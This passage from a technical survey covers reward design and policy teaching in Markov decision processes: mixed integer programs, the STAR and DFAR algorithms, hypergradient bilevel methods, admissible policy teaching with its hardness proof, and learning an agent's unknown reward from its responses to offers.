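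Three value functions have to agree on the same policy. V is the agent's value including payments, V_G is the principal's value, and V_Δ is the expected payment. Each has its own Q function, for example Q_G(s, a) = G(s) + γ Σ P(s, a, s′) V_G(s′). The obvious way to connect V_G to the policy is to add up X(s, a) Q_G(s, a) over the actions, but this multiplies two unknowns. The program instead uses two inequalities for every state and action:

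Q_G(s, a) − M(1 − X(s, a)) ≤ V_G(s) ≤ Q_G(s, a) + M(1 − X(s, a)).

M is a large constant, and the technique is known as the big-M method. If X(s, a) = 1, the terms with M vanish and V_G(s) must equal Q_G(s, a). If X(s, a) = 0, M makes both inequalities so loose that they have no effect. The whole program is:

- maximise V_G(start)
- the agent chooses one action in each state, so the X(s, a) in a state add up to 1
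- V(s) ≥ Q(s, a) for every action, and V(s) ≤ Q(s, a) + M(1 − X(s, a)), so the chosen action is the agent's best
- V_G and V_Δ follow the chosen actions through pairs of inequalities like the one above
- V_Δ(start) ≤ Dmax, and every payment lies between 0 and a cap Δmax

Only the agent's value must be the highest available. The other two values measure how the agent's choice affects the principal's goals and spending. Another constraint can require the chosen action to beat the others by the strictness margin ε.

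The size of M affects how quickly a solver finishes. Solvers usually begin by allowing the X variables to be fractions, which gives an upper limit on what the principal can achieve, and then fix the variables one by one. For the agent's value, M must cover the widest possible gap, (Δmax + max R − min R)/(1 − γ). In the child's problem with a cap of 6, this is 18, and with γ = 0.9 it would be 90. Even when M is 18, setting X to one half for both actions in a state loosens the constraint by 9, which is far more than any real difference between the child's options. The upper limit is then too high to rule much out. Zhang and Parkes therefore made each constant as small as they could.

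They tested the program on random versions of the walk home, with a budget that usually allowed the parents to get the child home after a visit to the Park but rarely without one. On a 2008 desktop computer, problems with 16 states took about 20 seconds and problems with 20 states took 4 to 7 minutes. Computers and solvers have since become much faster, so the growth in running time matters more than the times themselves. Adding four states made the program at least twelve times slower, and the increase looked exponential.

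*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* uses a newer program based on occupancy measures. An occupancy measure m(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. Both parties' values are weighted sums of these numbers, so the program no longer needs big-M constraints to express the principal's value. It still needs integer variables to express the agent's choice, because for each action in each state, either m(s, a) is zero or the action is among the agent's best.

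The same paper has an example in which the result depends on how the agent breaks a tie. An agent on a small grid can reach a goal worth 3, or pass through a marked square on the way to a goal worth 2. The principal gets 1 if the agent visits the marked square, and can place a bonus of at most 1 there. Offering the whole budget makes the two routes equally good for the agent. The principal gets 1 if the agent breaks the tie in the principal's favour and 0 otherwise, and no other offer within the budget does better. A program that assumes favourable ties would report a value of 1, while one with a strictness margin would report 0.

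### Limiting payments or limiting offers

The programs also differ in what the budget limits. Zhang and Parkes limit the expected discounted payment, whereas *Robust Reward Design* and Ben-Porat and colleagues limit the sum of the bonuses on offer. In the child's problem with payments at Home, this difference changes the budgets at which the parents' value jumps.

| Behaviour | Expected payment | Sum of offers |
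|---|---|---|
| Park, then Home at once | 0.25 | 1 |
| straight Home | 2.5 | 5 |

Parents with a budget of 3 can therefore get the child to go straight Home if the budget limits what they expect to pay, but not if they have to set the full amount aside.

The difference between a budget on offers and a budget on expected payments is larger when chance determines which offers are paid. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that their version of the problem is NP-hard with another knapsack construction, in which the agent comes to just one item, chosen at random. If the items are A, B and C, each has a probability of one third. The principal must decide on its offers beforehand, so offering 3 for A and 4 for B uses 7 of a budget on offers, although the expected payment is only 7/3. A budget of 7 on expected payments would cover all three items, since together they cost 4 on average, but the principal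 would still have to pay 5 if the agent came to C.

### An offer that leaves the agent no better off

Ben-Porat and colleagues gave the first efficient algorithms with proven guarantees for two broad classes of the problem. Their agent acts for a fixed number of steps H, and neither party discounts future rewards. The principal offers bonuses for state-action pairs, and the sum of these offers cannot exceed a budget B.

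In the introductory example, the agent makes two moves, each left or right, with no chance involved. Three of the possible paths matter.

| Path | Value to the agent | Value to the principal |
|---|---|---|
| left, right | 8 | 2 |
| left, left | 7 | 3.5 |
| right, right | 6 | 5 |

Without a bonus, the agent goes left and then right, and the principal gets 2. With a budget of 1, the principal can offer the whole amount for going left on the second move. "Left, left" is then worth 8 to the agent, the same as "left, right". The agent breaks the tie in the principal's favour, and the principal's value rises to 3.5. The path the principal likes best would require a budget of 2.

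The agent gets 8 with or without the bonus. Ben-Porat and colleagues show that this holds quite generally in trees. When the principal induces a policy with the smallest possible total of bonuses, the agent's value in every state is the same as it was with no bonuses at all. This is their indifference observation. The bonus needed for action a in state s is

Q⁰(s, π⁰(s)) − Q⁰(s, a),

where π⁰ is the policy the agent follows without bonuses and Q⁰ is its Q function. Apart from the margin ε, this is the cost of control that Savas and colleagues use.

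As in their method, an action's price does not depend on payments elsewhere, so an algorithm that works backwards from the final states can calculate every price once, before the principal decides what to buy.

### STAR: trees with chance

The first class consists of stochastic trees, in which every state can be reached from only one other state, though chance may decide which branch the agent takes. Ben-Porat and colleagues suggest supply chains as an application, because early purchasing decisions determine the later options in manufacturing and distribution. The problem is easy on a tree without chance, where the principal only has to pick one of the final states, but it remains NP-hard when chance is involved, as the random knapsack shows.

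The STAR algorithm, which is for trees, divides the budget into small units of size ε and works from the final states back to the start. For every state and amount of budget, it records the most the principal can get from that point on. To calculate an entry, it considers each action, sets aside the bonus for that action, and finds the best way to divide the rest among the states that might follow. It then keeps the best action. When it reaches the start, it traces the recorded choices forwards to recover the bonuses.

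In the random knapsack, the entry for item A is 4 if the state receives at least 3 units of budget. The entry for B is 5 with at least 4 units, and the entry for C is 6 with at least 5. Below these thresholds, the entries are 0. At the start, STAR compares the ways of dividing 7 units. It gives 3 to A and 4 to B, for an expected value of (4 + 5)/3 = 3.

Rounding causes the only error. If the units had a size of 2, STAR would set aside 4 for A instead of 3, so A and B together would need 8. The guarantee allows for this by giving the algorithm some extra money. With a budget of B + ε|S|, where |S| is the number of states, STAR achieves at least the best value possible with B. By choosing ε suitably, the principal can keep the excess to any fraction α of the budget, and the running time is then at most proportional to

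|A| |S| k (|S|/α)³,

where |A| is the number of actions and k is the largest number of states that can follow an action.

This is polynomial, but it can still require a lot of computation. For a tree with 100 states, two actions, two branches and an excess of one per cent, the expression equals 400 trillion. With an excess of ten per cent, it equals 400 billion.

The extra money can also make a large difference, even when it is a small percentage of the budget. A principal who must not overspend can run STAR with a slightly smaller budget, but the guarantee is then relative to the best value for that smaller budget. In the knapsack with a capacity of 7, losing one per cent of the capacity reduces the best total from 9 to 6, because A and B no longer fit together.

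### DFAR: processes without chance

In the second class, transitions are deterministic, but different paths may lead to the same state. STAR does not work here, because a shared state would get a separate budget from each path into it. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that this class, too, is NP-hard. It includes the problem of finding the shortest route through a network when the route's total weight must not exceed a limit.

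The second algorithm, DFAR, relies on a test that works when outcomes are deterministic. The agent then collects every bonus on its path, so the bonuses only need to add up to what the agent gives up by taking that path. The principal can therefore induce a path exactly when the agent's own value from it falls short of its best value by at most the budget B. The test fails for the random knapsack, where the agent gives up 4 on average by taking all three items, but the bonuses offered must add up to 12. If the budget limited expected payments rather than total offers, and the principal could pay for actions, the test would also work when outcomes are random.

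DFAR works backwards from the final states. For each state, it records the pairs of totals that the agent and the principal can get by following the same path from there. It discards a pair if another is at least as good for both parties and better for one. In the two-move example, the pairs (8, 2), (7, 3.5) and (6, 5) all remain. A budget of 1 allows pairs in which the agent gets at least 7, and the best of these for the principal is (7, 3.5).

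The number of surviving pairs could still grow exponentially, so DFAR rounds all rewards to multiples of ε. If the rewards are multiples of ε to begin with, the result is optimal. Otherwise, DFAR may exceed the budget B by up to Hε, and its value may be up to Hε below the best possible for B. With five steps and ε = 0.01, both errors are at most 0.05. The running time is nearly proportional to |S| |A| H/ε when the process has no loops. If it has loops, the principal makes a separate copy of each state for each step, which multiplies the time by about H.

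Ben-Porat and colleagues tested DFAR on 10,000 random problems with five moves and ten actions at each, small enough for a computer to check all 100,000 paths. The average result always lay between the guaranteed value and the true optimum, and it approached the optimum as ε shrank. The rewards were random numbers because realistic rewards for both parties are hard to obtain. The experiment therefore confirms that the algorithm works as predicted, but it does not show how much a real principal would gain.

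Neither algorithm covers processes that combine chance with shared states, which include most realistic MDPs. *Sequential Contract Design for Budgeted Crowdsourcing* (2026) studies a related problem, in which a principal with a hard budget hires agents one after another and cannot see their actions. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm for that problem can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best result, even if all the agents are identical. This gives some reason for caution, but the hidden actions make the problem different from policy teaching, so the result does not carry over directly.

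### Gradient methods for larger problems

Exact programs are too slow for large problems and cannot be used when states are continuous. Many researchers therefore treat reward design as a bilevel problem, with the principal's choice on the upper level and the agent's best response on the lower one. They start from an initial set of payments and improve it in small steps. Each step follows the hypergradient, the rate at which the principal's value changes with the payments once the agent has adjusted its policy.

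This does not work directly for the agent assumed so far. If the parents raise the payment at Home from 0.5 to 0.6, the child's behaviour stays the same, but at 1 it changes abruptly. The hypergradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, which is why Ben-Porat and colleagues rejected the usual bilevel methods.

Most of the newer methods avoid the jumps by assuming entropy regularisation. The agent gets a small extra reward for acting unpredictably and chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where β controls how random it is. Suppose the agent has two actions, and the one the principal wants is worth 0.25 less to it than the other. With β = 0.1, it chooses that action about 8 per cent of the time, and a further payment of 0.05 raises this to 12 per cent, so the principal can see that the payment is helping. With β = 0.01, the agent is much closer to a strict optimiser,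 but the initial probability is about one in 72 billion, and the effect of such a payment is practically undetectable.

Kudo, Tanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Hypergradient Estimation for Decentralized Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, write the hypergradient in a form that is easy to interpret. One part is the direct effect of a change on the principal's rewards and on the movements between states. The other is the effect through the agent's behaviour. For each action, it multiplies two quantities:

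(benefit of the action to the principal / β) × (change in the agent's Q value).

The benefit of an action in a given state is the principal's value if the agent takes that action, minus the principal's average value over all the actions the agent might take in that state. The principal should therefore make actions with a positive benefit more attractive to the agent.

These methods guarantee much less than the mixed integer program. Thoma, Pasztor and colleagues (2024) prove in *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment* that their method, HPGD, approaches a stationary point, where no small change in the payments brings a noticeable improvement, though a larger change may bring a substantial one.

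*Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (Wei, Han and Fu, 2026) gives an example with two agents. The principal gets 5 if one of them changes its destination and 6 if both do. Getting the first agent to change costs 1, and getting the second to change costs 2. The best choice is to pay only the first, for a net value of 4. Paying only the second or paying both gives 3, and paying neither gives 0. All four choices are stationary points. A method that starts with no payments stays there, because a small payment costs money without changing either agent's destination.

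The main experiment shows how much the initial guess about the agents' policies can matter. Two robots on a six-by-six grid prefer one goal, and the principal pays them to go to others. The method ran three times, starting each time with the same payments but a different guess about the robots' policies.

| Initial guess | Principal's final value after costs |
|---|---|
| the robots' best responses to the initial payments | 0.07 |
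| the policies best for the principal | 8.94 |
| one robot likely to go where the principal wants, the other unlikely | 1.75 |

All three runs satisfied the convergence test. The most natural starting guess, that the robots respond optimally to the initial payments, led to the worst result. A principal can try many starting points and keep the best outcome, but it will not learn how far that outcome is from the optimum. A solver for the mixed integer program gives an upper limit on the optimum even if it stops early.

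Other comparisons also depend on whether a method gets stuck in a poor solution. Thoma and colleagues tested HPGD on a grid of four rooms, where the principal used small penalties to steer an agent through a marked cell. HPGD succeeded when the agent was heading for the harder of two goals, while the two competing methods succeeded only with the easier one. Thoma and colleagues attribute this to random errors in HPGD's estimates, which can push it out of a poor solution. But Kudo and colleagues found that HPGD also often got stuck when β was small or the principal had many quantities to adjust.

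Most of the progress in 2025 and 2026 has been in reducing the information and computation the methods need. SoBiRL, which Yang, Gao and Yuan published in 2025, avoids second derivatives, but like HPGD it needs several observations of the agent in the same state. Kudo and colleagues' method does not need these repeated observations and has the same convergence guarantee as HPGD. *Bilevel Optimization over Saddle Points of Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2026) describes another family of methods, which replace the hypergradient with a penalty for any policy that falls short of the agent's best. If the penalty is large enough, these methods also reach a stationary point.

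*Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026) allows the agent to have constraints, such as safety limits. The agent may then have several best policies, and its response may not change smoothly. Saxena and Aggarwal therefore optimise the result of a particular learning algorithm instead of an exact best response. Their method also guarantees only a stationary point, and the number of samples in their bound grows with the inverse eighth power of the error, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 256.

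A method with better information about the agent can still get stuck in a poor local solution. In *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*, Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues (2026) compared a method that estimates the agent's reward with one that is given the true reward. Where small changes had very large effects, the method given the true reward sometimes got stuck in local optima that the other avoided. Kusaka and colleagues attribute this to a step in their estimation that keeps the hypergradient from becoming extremely large.

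Thoma et al. and Wei et al. also replace the hard budget with a penalty, subtracting the cost of the incentives, times a multiplier, from the principal's value. In the knapsack problem, adjusting the multiplier until the spending fits the budget is not equivalent to imposing the budget directly. The multiplier acts as a price per unit of weight, and the principal buys every item whose value exceeds its weight times that price. As the price falls, the principal buys A, then A and B, then all three. It never buys just A and C, which is the best selection for a budget of 8.

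## Ruling out actions instead of prescribing a policy

Some principals object only to certain actions and otherwise want the agent to do well under its original reward. For example, parents might object to their child lingering in the Park but still want the child to enjoy the afternoon. They would then accept either "Park, then Home" or "straight Home", but prefer the first because the child values it at 1.75 and the second at 0.5.

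Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022) formulated this problem in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*. The principal lists the permitted actions in each state. A policy is "admissible" if it takes a permitted action in every state it visits; its actions in other states do not matter. The principal can use the list to express knowledge about safety or security that the agent's reward leaves out.

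The principal replaces the original reward function R̄ with a new one, R. It can raise or lower the reward for any action in any state, with no limit on the total change. Its objective penalizes the distance ‖R̄ − R‖, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A change to an action's reward in a given state counts in full even if the agent never takes that action there.

The score ρ(π) measures how well a policy performs under the original reward. It is the expected discounted sum of rewards multiplied by 1 − γ, which turns the sum into an average per period. The agent may choose any deterministic policy whose score under the new reward is less than ε below the best. The principal looks for the R that minimises

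max [‖R̄ − R‖ − λρ(π)],

where the maximum runs over all these near-optimal policies, and every one of them must be permitted. The weight λ sets the value of performance relative to the cost of changing rewards.

Because of the maximum, the principal must plan for the worst policy the agent might choose. This extends the pessimistic treatment of ties to near-ties. If the new rewards put "Park, then Home" and "straight Home" within ε of each other, the parents must assume the child goes straight Home.

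A solution exists whenever at least one policy is permitted, because the principal can always make that policy attractive enough. It doesn't have to make all permitted policies equally attractive, which may be impossible. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) gives an example with two states and two actions, where the only forbidden policy takes the second action in both states. If the other three policies are all optimal, both actions must be optimal in both states, so the forbidden policy is optimal too. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) considers a weaker requirement, that all permitted policies score above some threshold and all forbidden ones below it. A single reward function can achieve this only if no mixture of permitted policies produces the same pattern of visits as a mixture of forbidden ones. Banihashem and colleagues' principal avoids both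 obstacles by favouring one permitted policy and letting the others score lower.

The problem would be easy if the size of the change did not matter, because the principal could attach a huge penalty to every forbidden action and the agent would choose among the permitted policies by its original reward. But *ROSARL* (2023) notes that large penalties may slow learning, while penalties that are too small lead to unsafe behaviour. It derives the smallest penalty that makes an optimal agent minimise its chance of reaching an unsafe state. Penalties also work less well on an entropy-regularised agent, which gives every action some probability. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) proves that a large enough penalty can bring such an agent as close to safety as the designer likes, but the guarantee remains approximate.

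### When actions do not affect what happens next

The problem has an exact solution when all actions in a state lead to the same next states with the same probabilities. The agent then only has to compare immediate rewards, and the principal can treat each state separately.

In each state, the principal promotes the permitted action a* with the highest original reward. Let μ be the state's share of all visits, with later visits discounted. The principal finds the threshold x that solves

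Σ max(R̄(a) − x, 0) = x − R̄(a*) + ε/μ,

where the sum runs over all actions other than a*. It sets the reward for a* to x + ε/μ, lowers every other reward above x to x, and leaves the rest alone.

Suppose there is one state, ε is 0.2, the permitted action is worth 1, and two forbidden actions are worth 2 and 1.5. If x is below 1.5, the equation becomes (2 − x) + (1.5 − x) = x − 0.8, so x = 4.3/3, or about 1.43.

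| Action | Original reward | New reward | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| permitted | 1 | 1.63 | +0.63 |
| forbidden | 2 | 1.43 | −0.57 |
| forbidden | 1.5 | 1.43 | −0.07 |

The distance between the original and modified rewards is about 0.85. Raising only the permitted action's reward would give a distance of 1.2, and lowering only the forbidden actions' rewards to 0.8 would give 1.39. The distance is computed from squared changes, so one large change adds more to it than several small ones with the same total. The principal therefore combines a bonus with penalties. The bonus equals the sum of the penalties. If it did not, the principal could reduce the distance by shifting all the changed rewards up or down together, which would keep the gaps between them.

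If the second forbidden action were worth only 1.2, the threshold would be 1.4 and the principal would leave that action unchanged. *A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints* (2024) finds a similar pattern when a designer builds constraints into the learning problem itself. The constraints become bonuses for what the agent should do more often and penalties for what it should do less often, and the smallest sufficient changes are typically optimal.

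Rarely visited states need larger changes. If the state in the example accounted for a tenth of all visits, a forbidden action there would affect the agent's score a tenth as much. The permitted action would have to lead by 2 instead of 0.2, and the state's cost would rise from 0.85 to 2.27.

Choosing among permitted actions is easy here because the action with the highest original reward also needs the smallest change in rewards to make the agent choose it. When actions affect later states, inducing the best permitted policy may require large changes, and the principal may do better overall with a policy that performs less well but requires smaller ones.

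### Why an open choice makes the problem harder

Accepting more policies never raises the principal's minimum cost, but it makes that minimum harder to find, because the permitted set can contain exponentially many policies.

For a single target policy, the rewards that work form a convex set, so the average of two solutions is also a solution. This property makes efficient methods possible. When the principal only rules out actions, some permitted policy needs to beat all the forbidden ones, and each permitted policy has its own convex set of solutions. The average of two solutions from different sets may fail. Suppose two permitted actions are each worth 1, a forbidden one is worth 2, and the margin ε is 0.2. Raising either permitted action to 2.2 solves the problem, but the average of these two solutions raises both to only 1.6, so the forbidden action is still worth the most.

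Banihashem and colleagues prove that even finding a rough approximation is NP-hard. For any constant p between 0 and 1, no efficient method can guarantee a cost within a factor of

√((|S||A|)^(1−p))

of the lowest possible, unless P = NP. When p is small, the factor is close to the square root of the number of state-action pairs, which is 100 for a problem with 10,000 pairs. The result holds even if λ is zero, so that performance does not matter, and for any positive ε and any discount factor between 0 and 1. This is much worse than the difficulty that came from the knapsack problem, where algorithms such as STAR can get close to the optimum in some classes of problems.

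The proof uses exact cover by 3-sets, a classic NP-complete problem. There are 3k elements and a list of subsets with three elements each, and the task is to find k subsets that together contain every element exactly once. With six elements and the subsets {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {4, 5, 6}, the solution is the first and last subsets.

In the translation, the agent moves at random to a state that represents one of the elements. There it can take a forbidden action or move to a state that represents a subset containing that element. Banihashem and colleagues choose the rewards so that, if the principal has raised the reward in one of those subset states by 1, the forbidden action is worse than moving to that state by the required margin. The principal therefore wants to raise the rewards in the states of enough subsets to cover all the elements.

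An additional state keeps the principal from raising them all. The forbidden action there leads to a random subset state, so each increase makes that action more attractive to the agent, and the principal can make only k increases of 1. In the example, it raises {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, at a cost of √2. If {2, 5, 6} replaced {4, 5, 6}, elements 1, 4 and 6 would each appear in a different subset, so the principal would need to raise all three subsets, one more than it can. It would instead have to change rewards in the element states or in the additional state. The construction contains so many copies of these states that the cost would then exceed √k by more than the factor in the theorem.

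Like other hardness results, this one concerns the worst case and does not mean that every practical problem is hard.

### Choosing a policy and its rewards together

Once the principal has picked a permitted policy, a convex program can find rewards that induce it at close to the lowest cost. Banihashem and colleagues therefore use a surrogate problem in which the principal chooses both a permitted policy and the rewards that force it. These rewards must make every near-optimal policy act like the chosen one in all the states the chosen policy visits.

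This requirement can make the principal change rewards unnecessarily. Suppose a single state has permitted actions worth 1 and 0.95 and a forbidden action worth 0.5, with ε = 0.2 and λ = 0. In the original problem, the principal doesn't need to change anything, because both near-optimal actions are permitted. In the surrogate, the principal must widen the gap between the two permitted actions to 0.2, at a cost of about 0.11.

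The extra cost has a limit. The solution to the surrogate always satisfies the original constraints, and its objective value exceeds the optimum by at most

(ε/μ_min)√(|S||A|),

where μ_min is the smallest positive share of visits that any deterministic policy gives to any state. The proof takes the best solution to the original problem and one of the agent's best policies under it. Lowering the reward for every alternative action in the states this policy visits by ε/μ_min is enough to separate it from all others, and the bound is the largest possible size of that change. In the small example, the bound is 0.35. With 100 state-action pairs, ε = 0.1 and μ_min = 0.01, it is 100, which is too large to be useful.

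The surrogate is just as hard to approximate, so Banihashem and colleagues search for a good solution without a guarantee that it is the best. Their algorithm, Constrain&Optimize, starts from the permitted policy with the highest score under the original reward and calculates how much the reward must change to force it. It then goes through the states this policy visits, starting where the value of the policy's action is furthest below that of the agent's best action. In each state, it temporarily bans the policy's current action, finds the best policy that remains, and calculates the new objective. If the objective improves, the algorithm keeps the ban and the new policy and starts again. It stops when no single ban improves the objective.

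The search must end, because each improvement permanently removes some policies. The result can't be worse than the starting policy, but it may be a local optimum. For example, the search can miss a better policy that requires two simultaneous changes.

Banihashem and colleagues also bound the cost of the change plus λ times the loss in performance. If the best permitted policy scores Δ below the agent's unrestricted best, this total is at least (λ + (1 − γ)/2)Δ and at most (λ + 1/μ_min)Δ plus the error term above. With λ = 1, γ = 0.9 and μ_min = 0.01, the total lies between 1.05Δ and 101Δ plus the error term. The total must therefore be large when Δ is large, but a small Δ does not guarantee a small total.

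### Cliffs, hacked actions and grass

The experiments compare the local search with two simpler approaches in three small navigation problems. One approach forces the best permitted policy. The other, QGreedy, forces the permitted policy with the smallest maximum loss of value across the states it visits. The table shows the objective's values with γ = 0.9, λ = 1 and ε = 0.1. Lower is better, and values can be negative because the objective subtracts performance.

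| Environment | Agent's unrestricted best (not permitted) | Best permitted policy | QGreedy | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 0.27 | 1.59 | 3.93 | 1.59 |
| Action hacking | −2.04 | 14.96 | 5.00 | 3.82 |
| Grass and mud | −9.54 | 9.46 | 17.26 | 7.92 |

In the cliff problem, the agent gets a reward of 20 for reaching the goal and −1 for any other step, and the principal forbids moves onto the edge of the cliff. The best permitted policy takes a longer path, and the local search finds nothing better. QGreedy's policy never reaches the goal because it moves back and forth between the start and the square below it, though no single move gives up much value.

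The action hacking problem has three goals, worth 50, 10 and 5. The principal forbids the action that leads to the goal worth 50, because someone might hack that action and send the agent to a bad state. The best permitted policy heads for the goal worth 10. On the way, the agent has a 20 per cent chance of slipping onto the branch with the goal worth 50, where the principal must make it turn down a large reward. The local search instead sends the agent to the goal worth 5. The agent chooses this direction before it knows whether it would slip, so the forbidden goal tempts it much less. The change reduces the objective from 14.96 to 3.82.

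In the third problem, the agent gets a reward of 10 for walking on grass that the principal wants to preserve. The best permitted policy takes a detour to the agent's favourite goal. The local search chooses a policy that leads to another goal, which scores lower but is easier to induce.

Banihashem and colleagues also varied λ and ε, and the local search still outperformed the two simpler approaches. Its advantage over the best permitted policy is partly due to its design, since it starts from that policy and accepts only improvements. The experiments do not compare the search with the true optimum, so they don't show how much better a principal could do. The algorithm also needs a table of all states and actions, which limits it to small problems.

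### Later work on sets of acceptable policies

Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues (2021), in *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, already let the induced policy be any member of a target set. They cared less about the size of the change than about finding rewards that speed up learning and are sparse enough for people to interpret. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) returns to a single target policy but reaches it by elimination in one of its proofs. The designer gives the learner's worst action the lowest possible reward and all the others the highest, then does the same to the next worst, until only the target action remains.

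The problem of choosing among policies also arises in *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026), which studies whether an attacker can steer a learner to a target policy at a total cost that becomes negligible relative to the length of training. The paper tests this with a single convex program and extends the test to targets that allow several actions in each state. The extension works only if all the policies a target allows visit the same states; otherwise, the attacker has to test them one by one.

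They explain the restriction with an example. An attacker may have rewards that make one policy best in all the states it visits, while another action at the start looks better to the learner. That action leads to a state that the program's constraints do not cover, where the attacker may be unable to make any target action the best choice. The set-cover construction has the same feature, since its permitted policies visit different subset states. When actions do not affect transitions, all policies visit the same states, so this problem does not arise.

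## Learning an unknown reward from the agent's responses

So far the principal has known the agent's reward. But parents rarely know exactly how much their child enjoys the Park, and a firm does not know what a discount is worth to each customer. The principal can still make an offer, see how the agent responds, and use the response to improve the next offer. Zhang and Parkes call this method active indirect elicitation. It is indirect because the principal asks the agent no questions, and active because the principal changes the incentives to produce new evidence.

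### Why watching the agent is not enough

Suppose the parents know every reward in the child's problem except r, the reward for each period of lingering in the Park. It was 1 in the earlier examples, but its true value for this child is 1.2. Without payments, the child lingers forever, which is worth 2r, instead of going Home, which is worth 1, so the parents can conclude only that r is at least 0.5. To induce "Park, then Home", they must pay more than 2r − 1 at Home. This threshold is 0.2 if r is 0.6 and 1.8 if r is 1.4, but the unpaid child does the same thing in both cases.

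A principal who knows none of the rewards also has to learn their overall size. If all the child's rewards were ten times as large, the child would behave the same without payment, but the parents would have to pay ten times as much to change that behavior.

In apprenticeship learning, a designer infers a reward from an expert's behaviour and gives it to a machine, so any reward that produces good behaviour will do, whatever its scale. Scale matters in policy teaching because, as Zhang and Parkes point out, the principal can only add to the agent's reward. The payments must therefore be in proportion to a reward that the principal has never seen.

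### Guess, offer, observe

The principal knows the states, actions, transitions and discount factor, and has seen the policy the agent follows without payments. To induce a target policy, it proceeds as follows:

1. List the IRL constraints that the unpaid policy places on the reward R, along with the known limits on its size. Keep only the rewards for which some admissible incentive would induce the target policy with the strictness margin ε.
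2. Guess a reward R̂ that satisfies all the constraints, and compute an incentive Δ̂ that would induce the target policy if the guess were right.
3. Offer Δ̂ and observe the agent's new policy π′.
4. Stop if π′ is the target policy. Otherwise, add the constraints below and return to step 2.

(P_π′ − P_a)(I − γP_π′)^(-1)(R + Δ̂) ≥ 0 for every action a

The principal offered Δ̂ and observed the response π′, so R is the only unknown in the new constraints, and they are linear in R. They always exclude the guess R̂, since an agent with that reward would have followed the target policy.

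The agent's policy gives the principal one constraint on the unknown reward for every alternative action in every state, whereas the answer to a direct question typically gives only one.

### The child's unknown reward

The parents have a budget of 0.5. The child collects the payment two periods after School, so the parents can offer at most 2 at Home. They also want a payment margin of 0.1 (ε = 0.05), meaning they offer 0.1 more than the amount that would leave a child with the guessed reward indifferent. If they guess r̂, they offer 2r̂ − 0.9.

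The child's behaviour without payment rules out any r below 0.5. The parents also ignore values above 1.45, which would require an offer of more than 2. Each time, they guess the middle of the remaining range.

| | First offer | Second offer |
|---|---|---|
| Possible values of r | 0.5 to 1.45 | 1.025 to 1.45 |
| Guess | 0.975 | 1.2375 |
| Payment at Home | 1.05 | 1.575 |
| Value of Home to the child | 2.05 | 2.575 |
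| True value of lingering | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Response | lingers | goes Home |

The first offer costs the parents nothing, because the child never collects it. They learn from it that lingering is worth at least 2.05, so r is at least 1.025. The second offer succeeds at a discounted cost of about 0.39, though a payment just above 1.4 would have been enough, at a cost of 0.35.

Zhang and Parkes no longer require the cheapest payments when the reward is unknown, so the parents can stop here, knowing only that r lies between 1.025 and 1.2875. If they want to save money, they can try a payment between 1.05 and 1.575, but the child will go back to lingering if the offer is too low.

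If r were 1.5, the parents would have to offer more than 2 to stop the child from lingering. They would try 1.05, 1.575, about 1.84 and about 1.97, and the child would linger each time. After the fourth offer, they would know that r was at least 1.48. Every remaining value of r would require more than they could offer, so they would give up.

### Two stopping rules

A principal with a target policy stops when the agent follows that policy or when no reward satisfies all the constraints. In the second case, no admissible incentive can induce the target policy with the required margin.

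A principal who wants the highest possible value needs a different rule, because a successful offer does not rule out a better one. In their value-based paper, Zhang and Parkes have the principal record the highest value so far and the incentive that produced it. The principal then considers only rewards for which some admissible incentive would raise the recorded value by at least a small amount κ. It stops when no such reward remains. The recorded value is then at most κ below the best the principal could have achieved with the margin ε.

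Suppose the parents again value the child's arrival Home at 4 and each period in the Park at −1. After the second offer, the best value they have obtained so far is 0.5. The only better behaviour is "straight Home", worth 2, and inducing it with payments at Home costs at least 2.5, whatever r is. The parents can therefore stop if their budget is 0.5, but with a budget of 3 they would have to go on and offer a little more than 5.

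This rule also eliminates a guess that the agent's response does not refute. If the agent does what the principal predicted, the guess may still be wrong, but the record rises. The principal has already chosen the best policy it could induce under that guess, so the guess offers no further improvement.

### Why the process ends

The strictness margin ensures that every wrong guess excludes nearby rewards as well as the guess itself. Excluding only the guess would not be enough, because there are infinitely many possible rewards.

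Suppose the guess differs from the true reward by less than δ in every state. The value of following the target policy then differs by less than δ/(1 − γ), which is what an error of δ in every period adds up to. The gap between two actions' Q values depends on the difference between two such values, multiplied by γ, so the error in the gap is less than 2γδ/(1 − γ). If

δ = ε(1 − γ)/(2γ),

this error is less than ε. Under the guess, the offer makes every target action better than the alternatives by at least ε in Q value. The target actions are therefore still the best under the true reward, and the agent follows the target policy.

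So if the agent does something else, the true reward must differ from the guess by at least δ in some state. The failure excludes a hypercube centred on the guess, with one dimension for each state and sides of length 2δ. The child's problem has only one unknown, so the hypercube is an interval. The first failure excluded 0.975 and everything up to 1.025.

Later guesses must lie outside all the earlier boxes. Any two guesses therefore differ by at least δ in some state, so boxes with sides of length δ centered on them do not overlap. Only finitely many such boxes fit into a bounded space, so the process must end, however the principal chooses its guesses.

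With the best-value rule, an offer can also lead to a better policy instead of refuting the guess. Each time this happens, the record rises by at least κ. This can happen only finitely often, because the record cannot exceed the value of the policy the principal likes best.

But the number of boxes can be enormous. Zhang and Parkes put it at (Rmax/δ)^|S|, where Rmax is the largest possible size of a reward. With 16 states, Rmax = 4, γ = 0.7 and ε = 0.01, this is about 10⁵².

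### Cutting through the centroid

The principal can do much better by guessing the centroid, the average of all the rewards that are still possible. For a target policy, these rewards form a convex set because all the constraints are linear. After a failed offer, the remaining set is also convex and does not contain the old centroid, so the principal can draw a flat boundary through that centroid with the whole remaining set on one side. The failed offer therefore rules out every reward on the other side.

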